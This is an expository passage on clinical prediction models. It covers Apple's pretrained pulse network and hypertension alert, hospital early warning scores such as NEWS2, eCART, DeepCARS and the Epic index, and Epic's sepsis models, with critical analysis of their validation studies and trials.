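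Self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn useful features without labels by training it on a task whose answers are already in the recordings. One version hides part of a signal and trains the network to fill it in. Another alters several recordings and trains the network to match the ones that belong together. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Apple used the matching method. A foundation model is a network pretrained on a large scale so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

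The pulse data came from 141,207 people in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, a US research project that Apple sponsors. The 19.9 million one-minute recordings total about 331,000 hours, which is only a little over two hours per person, spread over an average of 93 days.

Training starts with two different recordings from the same person. Software distorts both at random, for example by cutting out a stretch, adding noise or stretching time. The network condenses each one to 256 numbers, called an embedding. A small extra network, needed only during pretraining, reduces these to 128 numbers for the comparison. Training then rewards the network for making the pair more similar to each other than to recordings from other people. In simplified form, the loss for person *i* is

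$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between the person's own two recordings, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the first of them and a recording from person *j*, and τ is a constant set to 0.04. With only one other person, the loss is $s_{ij}$ minus $s_{ii}$, divided by τ. If $s_{ii}$ is 0.8 and $s_{ij}$ is 0.7, the loss is −2.5, and swapping the two values raises it to +2.5. Because τ is small, even a slight confusion between two people produces a large penalty. A second term in the loss, omitted here, keeps the embeddings from bunching together.

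This network's whole training task is to recognise people, an ability that inflated test results in cases described earlier. To tell 141,207 people apart despite noise and missing data, it has to learn stable features of their hearts and blood vessels.

Abbaspourazad and colleagues then tested what information the embeddings contained. They left the network unchanged, averaged each person's embeddings and fitted a linear model to predict questionnaire labels from the averages. They tested the linear model on people whose data had not been used to fit it. The middle column shows the results when the matching pairs were two distorted copies of one recording instead of two recordings from one person.

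| Prediction | Pulse, two recordings per pair | Pulse, one recording per pair | ECG, two recordings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 years old (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| Age (average error) | 3.2 years | 6.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Body mass index over 30 (AUC) | 0.918 | 0.766 | 0.797 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.951 |

The choice of pairs halved the error in predicting age. People made that choice from their knowledge of physiology, so expert knowledge still shapes a network that is given no rules. The pulse embeddings also predicted self-reported illnesses and medicines, almost always better than a model that used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and heart rate.

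The ECG embeddings did worse than the pulse embeddings, even when the pulse network was trained on a similar number of recordings. This may be because ECGs from the same person look so alike that the network can match them without learning much.

Matching a person's recordings may be a drawback for monitoring, because training the network to treat recordings from March and June as equivalent discourages it from registering what changed in between. This should matter little for a chronic condition but could matter a lot for a fever or the onset of heart failure. Abbaspourazad and colleagues leave changes over time to future work.

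They also list a reduced need for labels as a benefit of foundation models, but their main experiments do not vary the number of labels. The sleep-staging experiment described earlier did, and pretraining recovered only part of the accuracy lost to having few labels.

### An alert for high blood pressure

Apple released its hypertension notification in September 2025 (Apple, 2025). The watch records a minute of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep network, pretrained without labels on data from the Heart and Movement Study, turns each recording into a set of features, and linear models convert these into a risk score. The software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

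According to a file published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), the unlabelled recordings came from over 86,000 people, and the labelled ones from over 9,800 people who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. By its own breakdown, Apple used only about a third of the labelled group to train the model (3,216 people), and the rest to choose between versions (3,878) and run a final test (2,236).

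A training set of 3,216 people is small for a deep-learning product, and close to the roughly 2,800 people in the development studies for the irregular-pulse alert. But neither document reports how well the same network would have done without pretraining, so it is unknown how many labels pretraining saved.

A further 2,229 people with no diagnosis of hypertension took part in the validation study. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure every morning and evening. Of these, 1,863 supplied enough data.

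| Average blood pressure at home | People | Received an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated (120–129, lower figure below 80) | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134, or lower figure 80–84) | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or lower figure 85 or more) | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

Overall sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity 92.3%. Apple writes that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the sensitivity. Sensitivity was low partly because Apple chose a threshold that would keep false alerts rare. The *Review Summary* (2026) from Japan's regulator, PMDA, lists the goals set in advance as 90% specificity and 30% sensitivity, which would allow the product to miss seven in ten cases.

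Out of 1,000 people like those in the study, about 314 would have hypertension. The watch would alert 129 of them and miss 185. It would also alert 53 people without hypertension, so 71% of its alerts would be correct. More than half of the false alerts in the study went to people whose blood pressure was elevated, for whom a warning may still be useful. If only one wearer in ten had hypertension, the share of correct alerts would fall to about 37%.

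A missed case is more troubling because hypertension rarely causes symptoms and can lead to heart attack, stroke or kidney failure. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), gives likelihood ratios of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert, meaning that each result multiplies the odds of hypertension by that number. For people like those in the study, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 31% to 71%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 23%. A lack of alerts is therefore not a good reason to skip a routine blood pressure check.

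Wearing the watch for longer may not help much. In a two-year study covering six separate 30-day periods, 86.4% of the 187 people without hypertension never received an alert. If each person had an independent 7.7% chance of a false alert in each period, only 62% would have received none. The errors evidently tend to fall on the same people, mostly in the first month. If missed cases follow the same pattern, the watch will keep missing many of the same people, but Apple's summary includes no sensitivity figure for the two years.

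The network also misses a larger share of cases among younger and lighter people. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity was 0.69 times as high in people under 60 as in older people, and 0.67 times as high in people with a body mass index of 30 or less as in heavier people. Specificity was higher in both the younger and lighter groups. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease. Another possibility is that the network partly detects age and weight, which Apple's earlier pulse network could do very well, and raises the risk score accordingly. This would catch more cases among older, heavier people but also give them more false alerts, which matches the data.

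Neither Apple's paper nor the FDA's file compares the notification with a point score for age and weight in the same 1,863 people. The results for self-reported illnesses suggest that pulse signals carry information beyond age and weight, but they don't show how much of it this product uses. Without that comparison, the notification is good evidence that a pretrained network can work with few labels, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a readable alternative.

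### What an alert tells the wearer

After an irregular-pulse alert, the wearer can open the Health app to see when each irregular reading occurred and the beat-to-beat measurements. Anyone can see the uneven gaps between beats, even though the test used to classify them is secret. Owners of newer watches can also record an ECG on the spot. A doctor can review either record and agree or disagree with the alert.

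The hypertension alert offers much less. It notifies wearers that their data show signs of hypertension, without giving a blood pressure reading or identifying what in the pulse triggered it. Showing the linear model's weights would not explain the alert, because they apply to features that nobody has named. According to AAFP, the alert encourages people to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor.

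For high blood pressure, a cuff is probably more useful than an explanation of the alert. A cuff is cheap, works independently of the network, and can show that an alert was wrong, which a persuasive explanation based on pulse features might not do. But people whose high blood pressure the watch misses get no alert to prompt them to use a cuff. Apple warns users during set-up that the watch can miss cases, and the FDA's file includes the same warning.

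There is little evidence on how wearers react to alerts. Turakhia and colleagues listed stress and anxiety among the expected side effects of the irregular-pulse alert and planned to ask participants about them. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* reports on a smaller group in Michigan. Of 76 people assessed after an irregular-heartbeat notification, 26 (34%) reported mild anxiety about it and 6 (8%) moderate anxiety. The group's average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire was in the range that indicates no disorder. Most of the notifications came from a home blood pressure monitor and very few from a watch. The participants had contacted the research team, so the group probably leaves out people who dismissed a notification.

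A few people react much more strongly. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* recounts a 2020 case in which repeated rhythm notifications led to a series of unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and doctors. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but with millions of wearers, even a rare reaction would lead to many clinic visits.

The best available evidence on trust is what people did after an alert. Stanford Medicine (2019) reports that 76% of Apple Heart Study participants who received an alert and answered a survey had contacted a doctor, either through the study or elsewhere. This is evidence against a general refusal to act on opaque software, since the test for a single reading was secret. However, people who answer surveys are likely to be more engaged than those who don't, and only 44% of everyone who received an alert attended the study's first video visit. The planned questionnaires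 covered symptoms, medical care and anxiety, but not whether participants wanted to know why the watch had alerted them or whether a reason would have made them more likely to send back the patch.

### Who can pretrain, and who still needs labels

Few hospitals could repeat what Apple did, because the company makes the sensor, sponsors the study and has well over 100,000 volunteers who wear the device every day. Under the study's consent form, Apple cannot share the sensor recordings, so other researchers cannot train models on them.

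Outsiders have some alternatives. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) is an open-source foundation model trained on pulse signals recorded in everyday life, and *AnyPPG* (2025) was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, with ECGs to guide the training. A clinic with a few hundred labelled patients could start from such a model. It would first have to check whether the model suits its device, since sensors differ in their light channels, sampling rates and filtering.

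Pretraining does not reduce the number of labels needed for that kind of check. By the formula in the previous section, 740 independent patients are enough to check one finished model, whether it is a three-line rule or a network with three million weights. Hypertension is unusually easy to validate because a volunteer with a cuff can supply the label and the condition is common. Nearly a third of the participants had it, which gave Apple 585 cases from 1,863 people. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, finding as many cases would take about 58,500 people, all of whom would need a verified diagnosis.

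## Warning scores for patients who deteriorate on hospital wards

Testing a warning score costs a hospital less than testing a watch costs Apple, because hospital records already show which patients died or moved to intensive care. Researchers have used these records to compare interpretable scores with learned models on hundreds of thousands of admissions. Most comparisons concern clinical deterioration, which here means that a patient on an ordinary ward dies or becomes ill enough to need intensive care.

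### Seven observations and one total

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a point score that a nurse can work out without a computer. The table is based on the current version, NEWS2, from *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), by the Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors. The last two columns score an invented patient.

| Observation | Points | Patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
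| Breaths per minute | 12–20: 0; 9–11: 1; 21–24: 2; 8 or fewer, or 25 or more: 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more: 0; 94–95%: 1; 92–93%: 2; 91% or less: 3 | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air: 0; oxygen: 2 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219: 0; 101–110: 1; 91–100: 2; 90 or less, or 220 or more: 3 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 51–90: 0; 41–50 or 91–110: 1; 111–130: 2; 40 or less, or 131 or more: 3 | 112 | 2 |
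| Consciousness | Alert: 0; newly confused or not fully awake: 3 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0: 0; 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0: 1; 39.1 or more: 2; 35.0 or less: 3 | 38.5 | 1 |

The total is 7, which puts the patient in the highest risk band although no single observation scores 3. Points depend on fixed cutoffs, so a pulse of 110 instead of 112 would lower the total to 6. NEWS2 also has a second oxygen scale for patients who retain carbon dioxide, usually because of lung disease. On that scale, 94% on room air scores 0, which would also lower the original total from 7 to 6.

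The total also determines how staff should respond and how soon they should repeat the measurements. The Royal College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response to a total of 5 or 6, and for an urgent or emergency response to 7 or more by a team that includes staff with critical care skills. The College's *Additional guidance* recommends hourly measurements and an assessment within 60 minutes when a patient newly reaches 5 or 6, and continuous monitoring from 7. For lower totals, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a minimum frequency of every 12 hours at 0 and every four to six hours at 1 to 4.

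A hospital that adopts NEWS2 gets a rule for estimating risk and a rule for responding to it. If patients do better afterwards, either rule could be the reason.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. In 16,693 admissions (4.6%), the patient deteriorated, meaning that they died on the ward or were transferred from it to intensive care. The AUCs measure how well each score predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The last two columns show how many admissions each score would have flagged at a moderate threshold, and how many of the deteriorations were among them. The threshold is a total of 5 for NEWS and, for each other score, the cut-off with the sensitivity closest to that of NEWS at 5.

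| Score | Kind of model | AUC | Admissions flagged | Deteriorations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | Point score | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | Point score | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary score | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Logistic regression | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Point score | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

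MEWS, the Modified Early Warning Score, is an older point score. eCART, like XGBoost, is too large for a person to read, but neither it nor the other five are deep networks. The comparison therefore provides good evidence about learned models in general but little about deep learning.

The Epic index comes with the patient-record software of Epic, a US company. Edelson and colleagues class the index as artificial intelligence. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, it is an ordinal logistic regression model. Such a model is similar to a point score, but its points can be fractions and it gives a probability for each of several levels of severity. The index is a black box mainly because Epic owns it, and no peer-reviewed study of its development had appeared when Edelson and colleagues wrote. NEWS, which is public and simple enough for mental arithmetic, was evidently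 no less accurate than the Epic index, at least at Yale.

At the moderate threshold, eCART found 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but alerted on 41,540 fewer patients. That is about 24 fewer patients a day over the 56-month study, or three or four per hospital. For every patient who deteriorated, NEWS flagged about seven who did not, and eCART flagged about four. If each alert leads to hourly measurements and an urgent assessment, as the Royal College recommends, eCART would save nurses and doctors considerable time.

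At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS total of 7, eCART found 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer admissions. The Epic index flagged fewer admissions than either, but it found only 54% of the deteriorations, compared with 67% for NEWS and 76% for eCART. Counting missed events as zero, the median warning time was one hour for the Epic index, eight hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART.

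These detection rates come from a lenient test, in which an alert on Monday counted as a success if the patient deteriorated on Friday. Edelson and colleagues also tested whether patients deteriorated within 24 hours of a given score. By that standard, NEWS and eCART each had a sensitivity of about 52% at the moderate threshold, with positive predictive values of 9.5% and 17.3% respectively.

### Why eCART did better

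eCART had more information than NEWS as well as a more complicated model. It uses dozens of additional inputs, including trends. Two of its most influential are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the previous 24 hours, which none of the other five scores includes. Trends can also prevent false alerts about patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as people with a chronic irregular heartbeat.

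The gap of 0.066 between the AUCs of eCART and NEWS shows how much accuracy a hospital gives up by using NEWS as it stands. A readable score could also award points for yesterday's lowest blood pressure, but no one gave a point score the same inputs as eCART, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital gives up by insisting on a readable model.

Two of the study's authors, Edelson and Churpek, have a financial interest in eCART, the score that performed best. Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and both receive royalties from a patent on it. The result held at all seven hospitals, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study's authors also chose the comparison and the thresholds.

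The ranking of the Epic index is less certain. Edelson and colleagues calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic index was running in the hospitals at the time. If a high index led to treatment that prevented a deterioration, the researchers would have counted a useful alert as a false one. An alert that led to a transfer to intensive care would instead have made the index look more accurate. Results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier studies, which took place at other US universities and defined deterioration differently.

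### What a higher AUC is worth

Ranking patients by risk more accurately does not always help many of them. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared NEWS with boosted trees on 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The trees used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history as well as vital signs. They predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS.

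The Danish researchers then calculated the net benefit of each model, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of correct ones:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *TP* is the number of correct alerts, *FP* the number of false ones, *n* the number of patients and *p* the lowest risk at which staff would want an alert. If *p* is 5%, staff would accept 19 unnecessary assessments to find one dying patient, so each false alert subtracts a nineteenth of a correct one. Among 10,000 patients, a model with 30 correct and 380 false alerts has a net benefit of 10 (30 minus 20). A second model with 30 correct and 342 false alerts has a net benefit of 12 (30 minus 18).

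The boosted trees' largest advantage over NEWS was 1.8 per 10,000 patients. The Danish researchers describe this as additional correct identifications of patients who die, but the example shows that a model can gain that much without identifying any more of these patients.

The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in a version covering slightly fewer admissions. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports the study's results by level of risk. The trees' advantage was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS total of 4 or less, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a total of 7 or more. The high-risk group is presumably small, since the advantage across all patients was only 1.9 per 10,000.

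This supports using complex models for patients who are already very ill, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to NEWS. Limiting the group to patients with a total of at least 7 removes much of the variation in scores that NEWS uses to tell patients apart, while the trees can also use blood tests and medical history, which NEWS never includes. The finding may reflect the extra information as much as the model's complexity.

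If one correct alert is again taken to be worth 19 unnecessary assessments, eCART's advantage over NEWS at Yale's moderate threshold is about 58 per 10,000 admissions. The two results are compatible because Edelson and colleagues counted transfers to intensive care as well as deaths, which gave them many more events to predict, and judged each admission by its highest score. A hospital's decision should depend on which events it wants to prevent and how burdensome it finds unnecessary assessments.

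The Danish researchers also tested a simpler version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, which would save about three minutes per patient encounter. The AUC fell to 0.879, but adding age and sex raised it to 0.908, slightly above that of full NEWS. Without age and sex, the shortened score lost only 0.1 per 10,000 in net benefit for low-risk patients but 60.2 for high-risk patients, so a hospital could not safely use it for everyone.

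### A deep network with four vital signs

DeepCARS, from the South Korean company VUNO, is a deep network that predicts cardiac arrest on ordinary wards. Its only inputs are heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that DeepCARS uses all the measurements since admission, whereas NEWS2 uses only the latest set. Whenever a nurse enters new values, DeepCARS calculates a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of an arrest within 24 hours.

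The data behind its forerunner covered about 52,000 patients, of whom 419, or about one in 124, had a cardiac arrest. *Sudden cardiac arrest* (2025), by Srivats, Zghyer and colleagues, reviews this work alongside other prediction models. Arrests are rare but easy to label, because hospitals already record every one and no expert has to interpret a signal. Each patient also contributes many sets of measurements. The shortage of arrests is therefore less of an obstacle to deep learning than it would be if specialists had to read 52,000 recordings.

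Gim, Lim and colleagues tested DeepiCARS, a related product for intensive care, in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (November 2026). The model combines boosted trees with a recurrent network that has the same kind of memory units as the Salzburg stress detector. Its training data came from 81,790 admissions at one Seoul hospital, 4,864 of which included an arrest or a death. Gim and colleagues then ran the unchanged model on 30,487 admissions to a different hospital.

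The model used vital signs, level of consciousness, age, sex and 21 laboratory values, and had an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.823 for NEWS2. However, 2,129 of the 2,782 events were deaths without attempted resuscitation. Some of these probably followed a decision to stop treatment, and predicting such deaths is easier and less useful. For the 653 arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, the model's AUC was 0.870, compared with 0.716 for NEWS2.

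In the 12 hours before an event, a NEWS2 total of 7 or more flagged 40% of the measurement points, while DeepiCARS flagged 77% at a threshold that produced no more alarms. But the DeepiCARS score often rose too early to help staff time a response. In 54% of the admissions with an event, it was already above this threshold when the 12-hour window opened, and it had typically first crossed the threshold about three days before the event.

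The choice of measurements also made every score look better. Gim and colleagues left out earlier measurements from patients who later had an event, although an alert at those times would have been premature. Counting such alerts as false lowered the AUC of DeepiCARS to 0.938. At a slightly lower threshold, the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 33% to 13%.

Gim and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on the same patients and features, and all three ranked patients less accurately than DeepiCARS. This is some evidence in favour of the network itself, and a fairer test of model type than comparing DeepiCARS with NEWS2, which was designed for wards and uses no laboratory values. The study did not test whether any patient benefited. Gim and one other author work for VUNO.

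### Fifteen arrests against thirty-one

VUNO can cite a ward trial of DeepCARS, published in January 2026, as evidence of benefit. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 35,627 admissions to Inha University Hospital during 2023. Of these, 2,906 triggered an alert, and staff could decide whether to act on it.

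In 1,409 of the alerted admissions, staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest. In the other 1,497, staff did neither, and 31 patients (2.07%) had an arrest. After adjustment for age, sex, department and a few other differences, the risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower in the group with a response. Deaths in hospital were also less common in that group, at 1.70% against 2.74%.

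Staff response, not trial assignment, determined which group a patient joined, and that response depends on much besides the alert. Many of the patients without a response came in when the rapid response team was off duty (nights, weekends and holidays). Fewer staff of every kind work at those times, which could raise the risk of an arrest regardless of the software.

Timing creates another problem. Patients counted in the response group only if they survived until somebody responded. Someone who had an arrest before staff could act would apparently count against usual care, even if staff were on their way. Park and colleagues' survival curves start at the response for the response group but at the alert for the usual-care group, which gives the response group the same advantage.

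Even if responding made no difference, the published result could arise if 16 of the 46 arrests happened before anyone could respond. All 16 would fall in the usual-care group. The other 30 would divide about equally, since the groups were nearly the same size, giving the trial's reported totals of 15 arrests with a response and 31 without. The true number of early arrests may be smaller, but adjusting for age or department can't correct for them.

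Park and colleagues also found that patients did worse when staff took longer to respond, as one would expect if responding helps. But the response group had only 15 arrests, too few to divide reliably by the hour of response. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, and the team registered the trial in November 2024, almost a year after it ended.

Even without these flaws, the trial could not show whether DeepCARS is better than NEWS, because both groups had DeepCARS alerts. It compared responding to the alerts with not responding, and a hospital could run the same comparison with any warning score.

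### Epic alerts that send a team

The Epic index came fifth of six at Yale, but hospitals have reported good results with it. The largest of these studies, published in *NEJM AI* on 22 July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, according to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, from Becker's Hospital Review. The software recalculated the index every 15 minutes and texted the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest-risk category. Each message gave the main reason for the alert, Becker's reports.

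Rutgers Health reports in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The share of stays in which the team came rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted death rates give a 24% fall in the odds, so changes in the mix of patients probably account for part of the improvement.

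The adjusted figure corresponds to roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, alongside 12 more team visits. If the visits alone were responsible, one in every three or four of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. The hospitals also trained staff and spent years refining the alerts, and other aspects of care may have improved over the same period. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

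*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a smaller study, followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. When a patient's Epic score rose above a set threshold, an alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow a shared procedure. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only those above it trigger an alert, so the comparison removes much of the confounding that affected the DeepCARS trial. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care.

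That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* also counted calls to the rapid response team as escalations, along with cardiac arrests and moves to intensive care. If an alert led nurses and doctors to discuss a patient and decide not to call the team, the number of escalations would fall even if the patient's health did not improve.

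Alerts without an effective response have done less well. Park and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a hospital in Duke University's health system automated its NEWS alerts and saw no improvement in deaths or transfers to intensive care. They blame this on too many alerts. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, now describes a newer system that waits at least six hours between notifications about the same patient. Kim and colleagues mention a randomised trial, CoMET, that only displayed a computed risk to staff and did not improve patients' outcomes. Another trial, CONCERN, used a model based on nurses' records and reduced deaths, although mostly in the hospitals where its developers had built the model.

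Readable scores have no better record. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. The scores, mostly simple bedside ones, predicted deaths moderately well or better, but it remained uncertain whether using them improved patients' outcomes. One reason may be that staff often already know which patients are deteriorating. Edelson and colleagues could not tell how many of the alerts at Yale were for patients whose deterioration staff had not already noticed.

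### A randomised trial of the model

A trial can isolate the model's contribution by keeping the response the same and changing only the score. Kim and colleagues designed such a trial for DeepCARS, called VITAL-MD, at four South Korean hospitals. All four began with their conventional warning scores and switched to DeepCARS one at a time, in random order. The response teams kept their usual staff and procedures. DeepCARS ran silently before each switch, so the researchers can compare patients who would have triggered an alert then with those who triggered one afterwards.

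The main analysis will count every such patient, whether or not anyone responded. This avoids the central flaw of the earlier trial, because a patient's group depends on the hospital and the date. But staff know which system they are using, and four hospitals is a small number for a trial that randomises hospitals. As in the earlier trial, several investigators work for VUNO, but an outside research organisation will analyse the outcomes.

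The trial may also be too small. Kim and colleagues planned for about 7,000 patients with alerts and assumed that 6.7% of those under usual care would have a cardiac arrest. In the earlier trial, only 2.07% did, even in the group with no response. Among about 3,500 patients under usual care, the assumed rate would mean about 235 arrests, but the earlier trial's rate would mean about 72. Unless patients with alerts at the four hospitals are much sicker than those in the earlier trial, this trial could miss a real benefit. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect the first results in 2027.

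## Sepsis alerts and why clinicians trust or ignore them

A warning score can only help if staff respond to it, and often they don't. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a good case for studying why, because hundreds of US hospitals run software that tries to predict it. The program with the worst reputation was a fairly simple model, while nurses at Duke University Hospital readily accepted a deep network that gave no reasons for its scores. Both cases seem to count against the explanation that people who favour readable models tend to give, which is that clinicians distrust software when they can't see how it works.

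### One condition, three definitions

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which sepsis experts from across the United States reviewed patient cases and often disagreed about the diagnosis. Researchers therefore label patients with definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three such definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, where a sepsis model was running without showing its scores to staff.

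| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median onset after arrival | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so comparing AUCs from studies that define sepsis differently is risky. Hospitals can generate hundreds of thousands of these sepsis labels, but they lack labels that anyone can fully rely on.

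Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also depend on what clinicians do, because both require orders for cultures or antibiotics. If nobody suspects a patient's sepsis, that patient doesn't count as a case, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. A model can also look better than it is if it picks up a doctor's order for a blood culture, because it may seem to predict a condition the doctor already suspects.

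### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic, which also sells the deterioration index tested at Yale, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Like the index, it was a form of logistic regression, and outsiders couldn't inspect it because Epic kept it proprietary. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found a much lower AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covers 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged stays, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. In 660 of those 843 cases, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. Only the other 183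 patients, one in every 38 flagged, stood to gain much from an alert.

The labels probably explain much of the gap between the two AUCs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

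Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital would do first. It also said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and it counted the 183 patients as a benefit. The complaint about the threshold is fair with regard to the number of alerts, although the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

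Later evidence mostly supports the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, though results differed widely between hospitals. Dutta and colleagues report that in a second Michigan study, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment began were counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers suspected that the model was using signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

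STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) reports that Epic's sepsis software sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off. Interpretable rules may not have done better. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director told Healthcare IT News that the model was more sensitive than SIRS, a short checklist of signs of inflammation, and flagged 27% fewer patients. The 27% figure comes from Epic's own analysis.

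### What Epic changed

The second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first. Each hospital can train it on its own patients, and it defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

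| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues moved the onset back to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not change the Sepsis-3 result. But excluding those made after an order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the second version's accuracy may therefore still depend on doctors having already suspected sepsis.

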